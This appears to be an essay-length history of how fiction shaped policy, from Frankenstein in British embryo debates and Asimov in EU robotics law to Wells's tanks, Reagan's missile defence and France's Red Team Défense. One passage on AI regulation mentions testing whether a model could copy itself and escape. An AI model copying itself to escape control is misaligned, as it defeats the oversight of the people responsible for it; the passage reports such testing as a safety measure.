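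Reed said that real uses of AI had also alarmed Biden, including fake images of him and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The order fits these worries and his officials' advice much better than the film. It required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and it covered discrimination, jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

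### The Pentagon and *A House of Dynamite*

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials in the minutes after an unidentified attacker launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago. The military fires two interceptors, and both fail. Bigelow, like the makers of *The Day After*, worked without the Pentagon's help.

On 16 October 2025, shortly before *A House of Dynamite* reached Netflix, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo about the film, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. An official in the film puts an interceptor's chance of hitting its target at 61%. The agency wrote that its interceptors had hit the target in every test for more than a decade. That is accurate but covers only a handful of tests. Over the system's whole history, interceptors have hit the target in a little more than half of tests.

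The memo was written at the time and names the film, but it was meant to prepare the agency's leaders for questions. Trump had ordered a much larger missile shield in January, nine months before the film came out. The Reagan administration had responded to a film in a similar way in 1983, when it sent Shultz to ABC. In both cases officials treated a frightening film as a public relations problem and responded by defending the existing policy.

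### Decision, timing or explanation

There is no good evidence that any of these works reversed a decision. *The Cobra Event* is the most likely to have changed the timing of one, because the April meeting connects the book to the stockpile. People mostly cited *Contagion* and *Mission: Impossible* when explaining decisions that were already public. *The Day After* may have added to Reagan's sense of urgency, but the claim that it influenced the treaty comes largely from its director.

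Reagan had thought about nuclear weapons for decades, so he could fit *The Day After* into views he already held, whereas *WarGames* had introduced him to a new subject. Clinton was in between, since he already cared about germ weapons but relied on experts to tell him how serious the danger was. A story probably has the best chance of moving a leader to act when the leader is interested in a subject but undecided, especially if specialists nearby have a plan ready. Some of the credit then belongs to the person who passed on the book, such as the biologist at Hilton Head.

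Leaders' own testimony is unreliable because they have reasons both to exaggerate a film's influence and to understate it. Naming a film makes a good anecdote, but it can make a politician look frivolous. Hancock was playing down *Contagion* within hours of praising it. A more careful minister would never have mentioned it, so there may well be cases of real influence that nobody has heard about.

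## Science fiction in the language of lawmakers and campaigners

Parliaments print what their members say, so legislators who mention a story in a debate leave a record of it, whereas a president may watch a film at Camp David without leaving any trace in the files. But a reference to Frankenstein proves only that the speaker expected listeners to know the name. The speaker may have used it as part of the argument or only as decoration.

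One way to test whether a science fiction reference contributes to an argument is to remove it and see what the speaker can no longer claim. When members of Congress called the dialling scenes in *WarGames* realistic, they were using the film to explain how a break-in worked. That reference contributed a little to their report, but many contribute nothing.

### Frankenstein in the embryo debates

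In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to experiment on human embryos within strict limits. Parliament debated the recommendation for six years. For *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research* (1996), the sociologist Michael Mulkay read ten of the main parliamentary debates, along with 85 newspaper and magazine pieces from the last six months of that period.

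In a 1989 book, Robert Edwards, a pioneer of test-tube babies, blamed opposition to the technique on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state mass-produces people from embryos. He also wrote of Frankenstein "looming over every biological debate".

Mulkay found little sign of this. More than thirty of the 85 press pieces strongly opposed embryo research, but only one openly used science fiction, by reprinting four paragraphs of Huxley. In the five debates held between 1984 and 1988, opponents of research mentioned science fiction four times and supporters six times. In the later debates, each side mentioned it twice. In total, there were 14 references in nearly 600 columns of the official record. The numbers are too small to show that supporters were more inclined to mention science fiction, but they count heavily against Edwards's claim that his critics had built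 their case on its monsters.

The opponents' arguments mostly didn't depend on their references to science fiction. Baroness Masham recalled a film about "a man who was made in a laboratory" and went on to do terrible things. She then asked how people who weren't experts could control scientists, which is a fair question with or without the film. The Labour MP Dale Campbell-Savours mentioned Frankenstein's monster, but his argument would be the same without it. He predicted that parents would one day order a child who was tall, athletic or clever, "or perhaps even a Frankenstein monster if that is what one wants".

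Supporters of the research made more use of Frankenstein than opponents did. Frank Dobson told the Commons that the monster "impinges heavily on our subconscious", and Michael Meacher complained of "fantasies of futuristic horror". If fear of a fictional monster explained the opposition, supporters hardly needed to answer objections they would otherwise have had to address.

Supporters could make this charge even against opponents who had mentioned no book, because the opponents' speeches often had the plot of one. In 1988 Trevor Skeet predicted that scientists would ignore the law and clone humans, "not in a lifetime but in two lifetimes". Meacher's own forecast, that embryo cells might some day repair a damaged heart or brain, was just as bold, but nobody called it science fiction. Mulkay suggests this was because there was no well-known genre of hopeful stories to compare it to. Both men's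 forecasts had some basis, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

The supporters of embryo research won in 1990, when Parliament approved a restricted form of it. Mulkay concludes that the horror stories probably weakened the campaign against the research, though he admits that nobody can be certain. Press coverage is another possible explanation. In November 1987 the tabloid *Today* ran the headline "Clamp on Frankenstein Scientists", and *The Sun* printed a still from the film, but neither paper kept this up. As the lobby for research became better organised, the tabloids increasingly featured happy mothers and healthy babies. They had liked the technology from the start. Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate* (1997) reports that the *Daily Mail* greeted the first test-tube baby in 1978 with the words "Here she is - the Lovely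 Louise".

The government also made concessions on the things that frightened people. It proposed to make human cloning a crime. When an MP brought up *Brave New World* in 1990, the health minister confirmed that the bill already forbade any research leading in that direction. These concessions may have mattered more than the mockery, since they let nervous MPs vote for research while also voting to ban what they feared.

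### The European Parliament on Frankenstein and Asimov

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose a law on robots. Members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

The first recital of the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) cites Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots as evidence that people "have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". Recitals are clauses starting with "whereas" that give the reasons for the requests in the numbered paragraphs that follow.

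None of the four creations in the recital is a machine. Frankenstein used body parts, Pygmalion carved a statue, the Golem is made of clay, and Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh. The recital had opened the text since the European Parliament's draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), and the members would probably have lost little by deleting it. Keeping it made them look somewhat undignified, and lawyers wondered in SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

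Members of the European Parliament took Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics seriously enough to print them in a footnote, along with his later law against harming humanity. Under the three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The footnote dated the story that introduced the laws a year too late.

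In the recital, members wrote that Asimov's laws "must be regarded as being directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots", since nobody can turn them into machine code. This is a strange reading, because Asimov addressed his laws to the robots, and the duty of self-preservation makes no sense when applied to a manufacturer. Members seem to have wanted a familiar name to introduce the point that people must answer for what robots do. In the next recital they moved on to liability, transparency and accountability, on which Asimov had nothing to offer.

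### The "electronic person"

The resolution's most famous proposal sounds like something from a novel. Members asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Legal personhood for robots was the last of six options for compensating people whom robots had harmed. The others included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund. Personhood had an ordinary legal model, since lawyers have long treated companies as persons that can own money and pay damages. Members also wrote that at least for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". None of the six options depends on the references to Frankenstein and Asimov.

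The Commission could refuse to propose a law, but EUbusiness noted before the vote that it would have to give reasons. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood. One of their complaints was that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots. Edwards had used the same argument against opponents of embryo research, but it does not settle either question. The experts had a stronger legal objection, which was that making a robot liable might let its manufacturer avoid paying.

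The Commission never proposed the status, and by October 2020 Parliament had changed its mind. In a new resolution on liability, Parliament wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

### The British answer to Asimov

A group of British experts had already dealt with Asimov more thoroughly. In September 2010, two of the country's research councils brought together specialists in technology, law, the arts and social science to discuss robots and the public. The group put its rules online in 2011 and later published them in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

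The group thought it "impossible to address the governance of robotics without considering" Asimov's laws, because they were so well known. But it called them "fictional devices" and gave three reasons not to use them. They don't work, since a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm. Asimov's plots depend on loopholes in them. Most importantly, they are rules for robots, whereas any real law has to bind "the humans who design and use robots".

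Joanna Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, confirms that the drafters meant the first three principles "as corrections of Asimov's laws". Set side by side, they look like this:

| Asimov's law for robots | British principle for people |
|---|---|
| Do not harm humans | Do not design robots mainly to kill or harm, "except in the interests of national security" |
| Obey humans | "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents"; design and operate robots to comply with existing law |
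| Protect your own existence | "Robots are products"; design them to be safe and secure |

Because of the exception in the first row, the British principle lets governments order any number of military robots that kill, which Asimov's first law would rule out.

The group also argued about self-defence. An early version let owners build robots that could defend themselves against thieves and vandals, but the drafters deleted that provision because they did not think a robot should ever be armed for its own protection. Two more principles have no equivalent in Asimov. One is that designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. The other, which the group explained by saying that "a robot is never legally responsible for anything", is that it should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

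Asimov supplied the format of a short numbered list and a famous mistake to correct, but the duties themselves came from consumer protection and existing law. Alan Winfield (2011), another of the drafters, presented the result as Asimov's laws "updated", which was a good way to get people to read rules about product safety. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* lists an earlier rewrite of the laws, from 2009, by Robin Murphy and David Woods. It begins "A human may not deploy a robot" without meeting the highest legal and professional standards.

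The British Standards Institution built the British principles into its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. In the annex to its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament wrote that a code for researchers should consider "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is almost exactly the British wording. This similarity is much better evidence of borrowing than the mention of Asimov, though the borrowed idea was a correction to science fiction.

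### When campaigners mention the Terminator

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its name makes people think of films. Campaigners use the term "killer robots" to draw public attention to a complicated subject, according to a Good Authority article on a survey experiment about such language.

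Most scholars who link science fiction to world politics interpret films and infer an effect. Charli Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, instead interviewed leading campaigners and watched them work at important events. Her study is about what she calls constitutive theories, and the distinction between these and causal theories is important here.

On a causal theory, a film changed what people did. Without *The Terminator* (1984), for example, the campaign might have started later or not at all. On a constitutive theory, films give people a shared background for discussing an issue. Because almost everyone knows the Terminator, a diplomat, a general and a reporter can all immediately understand a campaigner's worry, and each can use the image for a different purpose. Carpenter's method of listening to how people talk suits the constitutive theory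 well, but it could not have shown that films caused the campaign.

The image both helped and hurt the campaigners. They had to persuade governments and armed forces to take a far-out subject seriously, while critics were ready to say they were exaggerating. Greg McNeal, writing in *Forbes*, accused them of using Hollywood figures for "scare-mongering". Carpenter replied that the campaigners had handled the problem in a balanced way, and in a blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she wrote that most of the science fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers. When UN talks on the weapons opened in Geneva in May 2014, for instance, a *Wall Street Journal* blog used the phrase "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", a reference to the second *Terminator* film.

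Campaigners sometimes used films. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, welcomed the 2014 remake of *RoboCop* in an article, saying that it hit "the right messages". The film suited her unusually well because its plot is about whether American law should let armed robots patrol the streets. The campaign worries about weapons that do what their owners want, so a film about a robot uprising would have been much less useful. Such a story suggests that the danger is far in the future and comes from machines that have turned against their makers.

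Carpenter observed that, in private, a silly science fiction reference could calm an ugly argument and remind people on opposite sides that they had watched the same television series. This kind of influence would not appear in the text of a treaty. Opponents of autonomous weapons later made their own film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), rather than rely on Hollywood's.

### Do frightening films drive AI regulation?

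Some American critics of AI regulation argue that decades of films and television series about computers and androids that rebel, malfunction and kill have taught audiences to see AI in a negative light. As a result, they say, audiences find drastic measures reasonable, such as a pause in development, a legal moratorium, or a federal agency that licenses advanced models. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) blames "relentless dystopianism" for shaping political ideas about AI and offers *The Jetsons*, a cartoon with a helpful robot maid, as a happier model.

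The critics can point to examples. After researchers warned in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, a British television presenter told one of them, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". The BBC's *AI threats*, which quotes the presenter, adds that the organisers of the warning had themselves used *WALL-E* (2008) as an illustration. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces today's fears to the nuclear war films made after 1945.

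But the people behind the proposals gave reasons that did not rely on science fiction. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the grounds that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. When Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that May, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Such an escape could be the plot of a film, but engineers can also test for it. The organisers used the helpless passengers in *WALL-E* to illustrate how people might come to depend on machines for everything, a worry that is just as strong without the film.

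Daniel Drezner has a more sympathetic explanation for the habit in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. People judge a danger by the examples that come easily to mind, and experts and ordinary citizens both turn to fiction because history contains very few technologies that nearly ended the world. If he is right, a film reference tells us almost nothing about whether the speaker has good reasons.

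The critics' argument is most useful against appeals to opinion polls. If films have made people more afraid than the evidence warrants, public support for a moratorium is weak evidence that one is needed. The argument doesn't answer the specialists' case, which depends on how AI systems behave. The critics' practical objections don't depend on films either. A moratorium may be hard to lift because people get used to it, and licences may protect large companies from competition.

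### Fiction and the EU AI Act

The legal scholar Nicolas Petit asked the European Parliament's special committee on AI how far the myths that literature attaches to a technology should guide the law. Anthony Rosborough (2021) noted this in *Science Fiction and AI* and asked the same question.

Two of the practices banned by the EU's AI Act of 2024 appear in famous works of fiction. *Minority Report* depicts predictive policing, and "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of *Black Mirror*, depicts social scoring in a society where everyone rates everyone else and a woman with a falling score loses access to flights and housing. Journalists compared the real practices to both stories. Some members of the European Parliament may well have done so in speeches, but there seems to be no documented case of a story changing either ban.

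The EU's AI Act names no novel, film or series. Legislators justified its ban on social scoring by citing the risk of discrimination and exclusion. They could also look to China's social credit system, and in 2019 the EU's expert group on AI had recommended banning large-scale scoring of citizens.

The history of the predictive policing ban fits *Minority Report* even less well. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it treated such systems as high-risk but legal. The Parliament's negotiators added a ban in 2022, citing the presumption of innocence and the risk of discrimination. Governments then narrowed the ban to predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing personality traits, so police may still use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Software that predicts where crimes will happen, like PredPol's, mostly falls outside the ban.

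In the recital on predictive policing, legislators wrote that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". A viewer of *Minority Report* might recognise the moral, but both the film-makers and the legislators could have taken it from the presumption of innocence, which was in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1789.

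## War novels and the choice of weapons

Armies and navies order weapons years before they might use them, so anyone proposing a new one has to describe a war that has not happened. Novelists have described such wars for the public since at least 1871. People have credited their books with inspiring a British spy agency, the tank, Reagan's missile defence programme and part of the American fleet.

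### Invasion stories and the Secret Service Bureau

George Chesney, an officer in the Royal Engineers, published *The Battle of Dorking* in May 1871, a few months after Prussia and its allies defeated France. In the story, a German-speaking enemy destroys the British fleet with "fatal engines", lands, and routs a brave but badly organised force of volunteers in Surrey. The Diplomat's *The Impact of Fiction on the Future of War* suggests that the two favourite devices of later war stories, the surprise attack and the super-weapon, began with this story. William Gladstone, the prime minister, attacked it in a speech that September, complaining that such alarms made Britain look ridiculous and led to more public spending. Chesney deserves little credit for army reform, because Gladstone's war minister had begun it in 1868.

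William Le Queux, a journalist and thriller writer, had closer links with officials. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who was campaigning for compulsory military training, helped him plan the German advance in *The Invasion of 1910* (1906), a novel that ran in the *Daily Mail*. The paper's owner then changed the route so the invaders would pass through towns where he hoped to sell more copies. Le Queux turned to secret agents in *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), which has chapters on the stolen plans of the Rosyth naval base and the secret of a silent submarine. The Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at the University of Exeter says in its bibliography that the book "led to formation of MI5".

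The inquiry behind that claim opened on 30 March 1909, when a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, met in secret to discuss foreign spies. According to The Independent's *Early secret agents*, the first witness was Colonel James Edmonds, whose War Office section was responsible for finding them. Most of his evidence consisted of reports from the public, of which he had received five in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. Le Queux, a friend of Edmonds, passed on letters from his readers about suspicious foreigners. One informant, whom Edmonds identified only as a well-known author, was probably Le Queux.

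Fiction therefore reached the inquiry through its readers. Edmonds was counting letters, and a novelist who told the public that German spies were everywhere would have increased the number of letters whether or not there were any spies. Lord Esher, a member of the subcommittee, was unimpressed and asked Edmonds whether he was worried about German waiters. Germany did have agents in Britain, but they were mostly a few men collecting naval information, nothing like the secret army in Le Queux's books.

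The naval rivalry explains a good deal without him. Germany had been building a battle fleet since 1898. Hiley (2009), in *The Failure of British Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914*, describes how a group of civilian strategists asked Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, in June 1907 to help them get an official inquiry into a possible German attack. They argued in a long memorandum that circumstances had changed since 1903, when the Committee of Imperial Defence had studied the threat from France. Two weeks before Edmonds testified, ministers told Parliament that Germany might be building battleships faster than it had announced, and the fear that it had misjudged German shipbuilding gave the government its own reason to want spies.

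The Secret Service Bureau, founded that October, soon split into a domestic branch, later MI5, and a foreign branch, later MI6. Fear of German agents in Britain explains only the domestic branch. The foreign branch spent much of its early effort gathering intelligence on German warships, which the Admiralty badly wanted. Britain would probably have set up a similar organization within a few years without Le Queux's writing, though perhaps less hastily and on better evidence.

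Military strategists dismissed Arthur Conan Doyle's *Danger!* (1914), in which submarines starve Britain by sinking merchant ships, according to The Diplomat. German submarines were attempting this within a year. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, took more interest in Hector Bywater's *The Great Pacific War* (1925), in which Japan makes surprise attacks on the American navy. The Diplomat reports that he visited Bywater in London in 1934, but that the novel only reinforced what he already believed. The idea of a surprise attack was not new to him, since Japan had opened its war with Russia that way in 1904.

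### Wells's land ironclads and the tank

H. G. Wells published "The Land Ironclads" in *The Strand Magazine* in December 1903. In the story, two armies are stuck in trenches until one brings up armoured machines, up to 100 feet long, with riflemen inside. The machines drive over the trenches and win the battle. British tanks first attacked German trenches on 15 September 1916.

Wells's machines run on pedrails, wheels with feet around the rim, which he borrowed from their inventor, the engineer Bramah Diplock. Wells named Diplock in the story and credited him again in 1917. The general idea was not new either. Tanks Encyclopedia's *Corry's Land Ironclad* points out that James Cowen had proposed an armoured fighting vehicle half a century earlier, and that the British had recently sent armoured traction engines to the war in South Africa.

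The Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors heard rival claims to the invention of the tank on six days in October 1919 (*Royal Commission minutes of meetings, 1919, on claims for awards*, 1919). Winston Churchill, who had run the Admiralty when work on the tank began, gave evidence on the first day. According to *Who Invented the Tank?*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, he said that Wells had already dealt with the subject and that nobody could claim to have invented the tank. *Inventor of "Tanks"*, another cable report, adds that he gave some credit to a dinner guest of the Duke of Westminster, whose chance use of the word "landships" (printed as "landslips") had fired people's imagination.

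Churchill later wrote that Wells had practically exhausted the possibilities of imagination on the subject of tanks. This was generous to Wells, but it also suited Churchill, because if everybody had known the idea since 1903, the credit belonged to whoever got one built in 1915.

King's College London's *The birth of the tank* goes further, stating that Churchill formed his committee on landships in February 1915 to develop Wells's idea. He had probably read the story, as The Past's *Churchill and the scientists* says he had. But documents from the time suggest that the idea came from a tractor. By his own account, Ernest Swinton, an army engineer, heard in July 1914 about the Holt caterpillar tractor, an American farm machine that ran on endless tracks. That October he suggested an armoured version to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence. Hankey wrote a memorandum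 on machines for taking trenches, and Churchill began his letter of January 1915 to the prime minister by agreeing with it. Churchill proposed putting armoured shelters on steam tractors and did not mention Wells.

In reply to the claim about Wells, Swinton said he had read the story when it came out, taken it for a fantasy and forgotten it. He had a reputation to protect, so his denial deserves the same caution as Harold Rosen's statement that he knew nothing of Clarke's satellite scheme.

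The hard part was one that Wells had not solved. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, began testing caterpillar tractors in February 1915 and gave up in June because they could not cross 12-foot trenches. A vehicle tips into a gap if its centre of mass passes the near edge before its front reaches the far side. If the centre of mass is in the middle, the tracks must be at least twice as long as the gap is wide:

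2 × 12 feet = 24 feet

William Tritton and Walter Wilson, who designed the first tank, ran its tracks right round a hull about 26 feet long, so they were much longer than a farm tractor's. Churchill's Landships Committee had also ordered machines on pedrails, the system in H. G. Wells's story "The Land Ironclads", but none were used in combat.

The Spectator (1919) reported awards totalling £18,000, of which Tritton and Wilson shared £15,000. According to *Genesis of the Tanks*, Swinton got £1,000, although the commission thought his advocacy was worth more and considered money an inappropriate reward for it. Churchill made no claim, but the commission recorded that the general idea had taken practical shape mainly through his "receptivity, courage and driving force" (quoted in Fletcher, 2013, *Churchill and the Tank (1)*).

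Lancelot de Mole, an Australian engineer who had sent the War Office a design in 1912, also made a claim. The commission called his design "very brilliant", according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, but paid him only his expenses because he could not show that it had led to the tank the army used. By the time the commission closed, about three-quarters of the more than 1,800 applications for all kinds of wartime inventions had failed or been withdrawn, according to figures in the Ashburton Guardian's *Royal Commission Ends*.

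Wells made no claim to the commission, and he would have done worse than de Mole because he had no design to offer. But the commission paid for inventions, and its rules were not meant for judging whether a story had changed what people thought possible. If Wells's story mattered, it was probably because it made Churchill "receptive" to a proposal that other ministers might have found absurd, though nobody can show that it had this effect.

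### Ronald Reagan's ray gun and the writers of Tarzana

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Less than a year later, the White House set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to research ways of shooting down missiles (Bateman, 2023, *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*).

In the film *Murder in the Air* (1940), Reagan played a Secret Service agent protecting the "inertia projector", a ray that stops aircraft engines in flight. The political scientist Michael Rogin later argued that the film prefigured SDI, and the two are similar, down to the promise that a perfect defence will bring peace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* mentions an "oft-told" tale that Reagan got the idea from a different film, Alfred Hitchcock's *Torn Curtain* (1966). Reagan's biographer Edmund Morris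 pointed instead to the Mars novels Reagan had read as a boy. Since people have traced one policy to three different stories, they are probably inferring influence from similar plots. Nobody seems to have found a document from the time in which Reagan or an adviser linked any of the three to the decision.

The Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy, organised by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, has a better claim. It met at the home of another writer, Larry Niven, in Tarzana, a suburb of Los Angeles. L5 News' *Space, The Crucial Frontier*, a report on the founding meeting, lists the novelist Poul Anderson, a former astronaut, aerospace executives and the weapons physicist Lowell Wood as present. One of the group's two goals was to plan a space programme for the following year that the Reagan administration would accept.

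*The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction, gives the fullest account of the council. The council's early 200-page report centred on missile defence. Supporters of rival systems often attacked each other's technology, so they agreed in a "Treaty of Tarzana" to back missile defence in general without choosing a design. The novelists mostly stayed out of the technical arguments and rewrote the scientists' jargon. Reagan reportedly read the whole report, and his first national security adviser, Richard Allen, asked for more.

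But much of this depends on Pournelle's memory. He told Griffin in 2017, 34 years after the speech, that its best-known question, "wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?", came from the council's report. Reagan's diary suggests a different source. On 11 February 1983, he wrote that a long lunch with the Joint Chiefs of Staff had produced a "super idea", which was to tell the world that America wanted "to protect our people, not avenge them". The chiefs could have got the phrase from Tarzana, but Reagan wrote the entry that same day and named the chiefs.

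Accounts differ on the chiefs' part in the decision. *The U.S. Navy in the World (1981-1990)* (Swartz and Duggan, 2011) credits Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, and his staff with a large role. Griffin stresses that the Pentagon thought the technology was not ready and feared losing money for offensive weapons. Both accounts may be right. The chiefs had recommended taking defence more seriously, and 40 days later the president announced a new era. He added the passage less than a week before the speech, and his secretary of state learned of it only two days before.

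Edward Teller, a physicist who helped create the hydrogen bomb, had been talking to Reagan about missile defence since 1967, when Reagan visited his laboratory as governor of California. He saw Reagan again in September 1982 to promote an X-ray laser. Wood, who attended the council, was Teller's protégé, so the novelists were partly repeating the arguments of physicists who already had access to the White House. The government could also build on existing programmes. The army had opened a missile defence site in North Dakota in 1975, though it soon closed, and by 1983 the country was spending roughly $1 billion a year on missile defence research.

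The writers' involvement is easier to trace after the speech, when they campaigned for and against SDI. The council met again in August 1983 to draft a response. Robert Heinlein wrote the introduction to a book promoting space-based defences and gave more than $40,000 to groups that supported them. Arthur C. Clarke told Congress that SDI was a "technological obscenity", and Isaac Asimov called it bad Hollywood science fiction. Clarke also published a satire in a Pentagon newsletter about a president whose "Budget Defense Initiative" would pay off the national debt with gold from seawater.

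Opponents of SDI made the most lasting use of the genre. The day after the speech, newspapers quoted Senator Edward Kennedy's attack on "reckless Star Wars schemes", and the name stuck, though Reagan hated it. As with Frankenstein in the British embryo debates, science fiction was at least as useful for mocking a proposal as for selling it.

### What Reagan told Thatcher about *Red Storm Rising*

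*Red Storm Rising*, by Tom Clancy and the game designer Larry Bond, came out in August 1986. In the novel, the Soviet Union invades West Germany and seizes Iceland to cut NATO's supply lines, but NATO wins without using nuclear weapons. On 11 and 12 October, Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, where they came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons but failed because they disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Margaret Thatcher telephoned Reagan the next day.

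Margaret Thatcher's adviser Charles Powell wrote that Reagan "strongly commended" Tom Clancy's novel to her. In Powell's summary, quoted in Milmo's *Ronald Reagan 'prepared for historic Cold War meeting by reading Tom Clancy'* (2015), the novel gave "an excellent picture of the Soviet Union's intentions and strategy". According to SBS's *Reagan urged Thatcher to read Tom Clancy*, Powell kept this out of the main record and put it in a separate note for a handful of senior people. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive entry for the note, *No.10 record of conversation (MT-Reagan phone call)* (2015), describes its contents as "particularly sensitive".

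The recommendation is unusually well documented. Powell had no reason to invent it, and he was so unfamiliar with the book that he wrote "(I think)" beside the title. Even so, Quartz's *Reagan to Thatcher* wrongly places the conversation before the summit, which makes the novel look like part of the allies' preparations.

How the book affected Reagan's thinking is much less clear, and the two main theories conflict. Griffin argues that it helped convince him that NATO could beat the Soviet Union with conventional forces, which made giving up nuclear weapons seem safe. Milmo suggests that it made him more suspicious of the Soviets, because the Soviet leader in the novel makes a generous arms offer while secretly preparing for war. Reagan did express deep distrust of Soviet motives in the same call. But when Thatcher objected that abolishing nuclear weapons would leave the Soviets with stronger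 conventional forces, he answered only that "we could have a strategy to meet that".

Griffin doesn't claim that the novel caused the offer at Reykjavik. Reagan had opposed nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and his own officials were telling him that American forces had improved. The novel was also poor evidence that NATO would win without nuclear weapons, because Clancy and Bond had assumed that nobody would use them. NATO's real plans included nuclear strikes, but they left those out because they disliked such weapons and thought them unnecessary.

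The navy praised the realism of *Red Storm Rising*, but the book's ideas came partly from the navy itself. For his earlier novel *The Hunt for Red October* (1984), Tom Clancy had relied on unclassified reference books and a $9.95 war game called Harpoon, according to a 1985 *Time* article quoted by the Naval Historical Foundation (2022). Larry Bond, who worked with Clancy on *Red Storm Rising*, had designed Harpoon while serving in the navy, because the navy's own war game was classified and officers could seldom play it. After leaving the service, he worked on official war games about keeping shipping lanes open. The Naval War College then used *Red Storm Rising* as a war game in a course for senior officers, much as later officers would recommend *Ghost Fleet* (2015).

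Members of Congress used the novel to argue for a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at satellites. In the book, an American pilot destroys two Soviet satellites with it. Newt Gingrich cited this in a House debate on 13 August 1986, and Thomas Downey, a Democrat, called it a "remarkable argument, based on fiction". The next year Senator Dan Quayle held up a copy and told colleagues that this technology "is what wins the war". These records from the time link the novel to a decision, but Congress continued to restrict tests of the missile, and the air force cancelled it in 1988.

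The claim about ships is weaker still. The Diplomat says the novel contributed to a belief that the Soviets could dominate the Atlantic, which "in turn led the Reagan administration to increase naval spending". It gives no source, and the spending increase came before the novel, which was published in 1986. Reagan's plan for a 600-ship navy was part of his defence build-up from 1981, and the navy was briefing its officers on a strategy for that fleet in 1982. Swartz and Duggan's *US Navy Capstone Strategies and Concepts (1981-1990)* (2011) shows the navy's budgets peaking in 1985 and then levelling off.

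The fleet grew from 490 ships in 1981 to 568 in 1987, but warships take years to build, so the navy had ordered the new ones long before Reagan could have read the book. In January 1986 the U.S. Naval Institute published a case for the larger fleet that already included a complaint about a "zero-growth" budget. Navy Secretary James Webb resigned in 1988 to protest cuts to the fleet, about eighteen months after Reagan recommended the novel to Thatcher.

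## Fiction written to order for armed forces

Tom Clancy and Larry Bond wrote *Red Storm Rising* for the public, and the American navy used it afterwards. Some armed forces now commission fiction directly. Its influence should be easier to trace, because the ministry that pays for a scenario has a contract, a date and a fair idea of which officers read it. But when France ran one of the most elaborate of these programmes, the Red Team Défense, from 2019 to 2023, state auditors later found its effects hard to measure.

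### How the French commission worked

France's Defence Innovation Agency, which looks for new military technology, decided on the project in the summer of 2019. It made the decision with the defence staff, the arms procurement directorate and the defence ministry's strategy directorate, according to the record of an Assemblée nationale hearing. ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats* describes the first plan, for a group of four or five writers who would play hostile states and terrorists and whose work would stay secret. By the public launch in December 2020, the team had about ten authors, scriptwriters and illustrators, and the ministry was publishing some of its work.

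*La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022), an account by people who worked on the programme, explains why the ministry wanted to look so far ahead. A nuclear missile submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one begun in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. Officers thinking about such dates tend to start from the wars they know. The ministry therefore chose writers with no military experience. The defence minister, Florence Parly, told them "Étonnez-nous!" (astonish us), and the ministry asked them to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060.

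The writers made up the Red Team itself. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), a study for the French research institute Ifri, lists four more groups. A Blue Team of ministry staff worked with the writers on the scenarios. A Purple Team of academics and a White Team of scientific advisers supplied expertise, and a Black Team coordinated everybody. Université PSL, a Paris university, recruited the writers and ran the work under contract.

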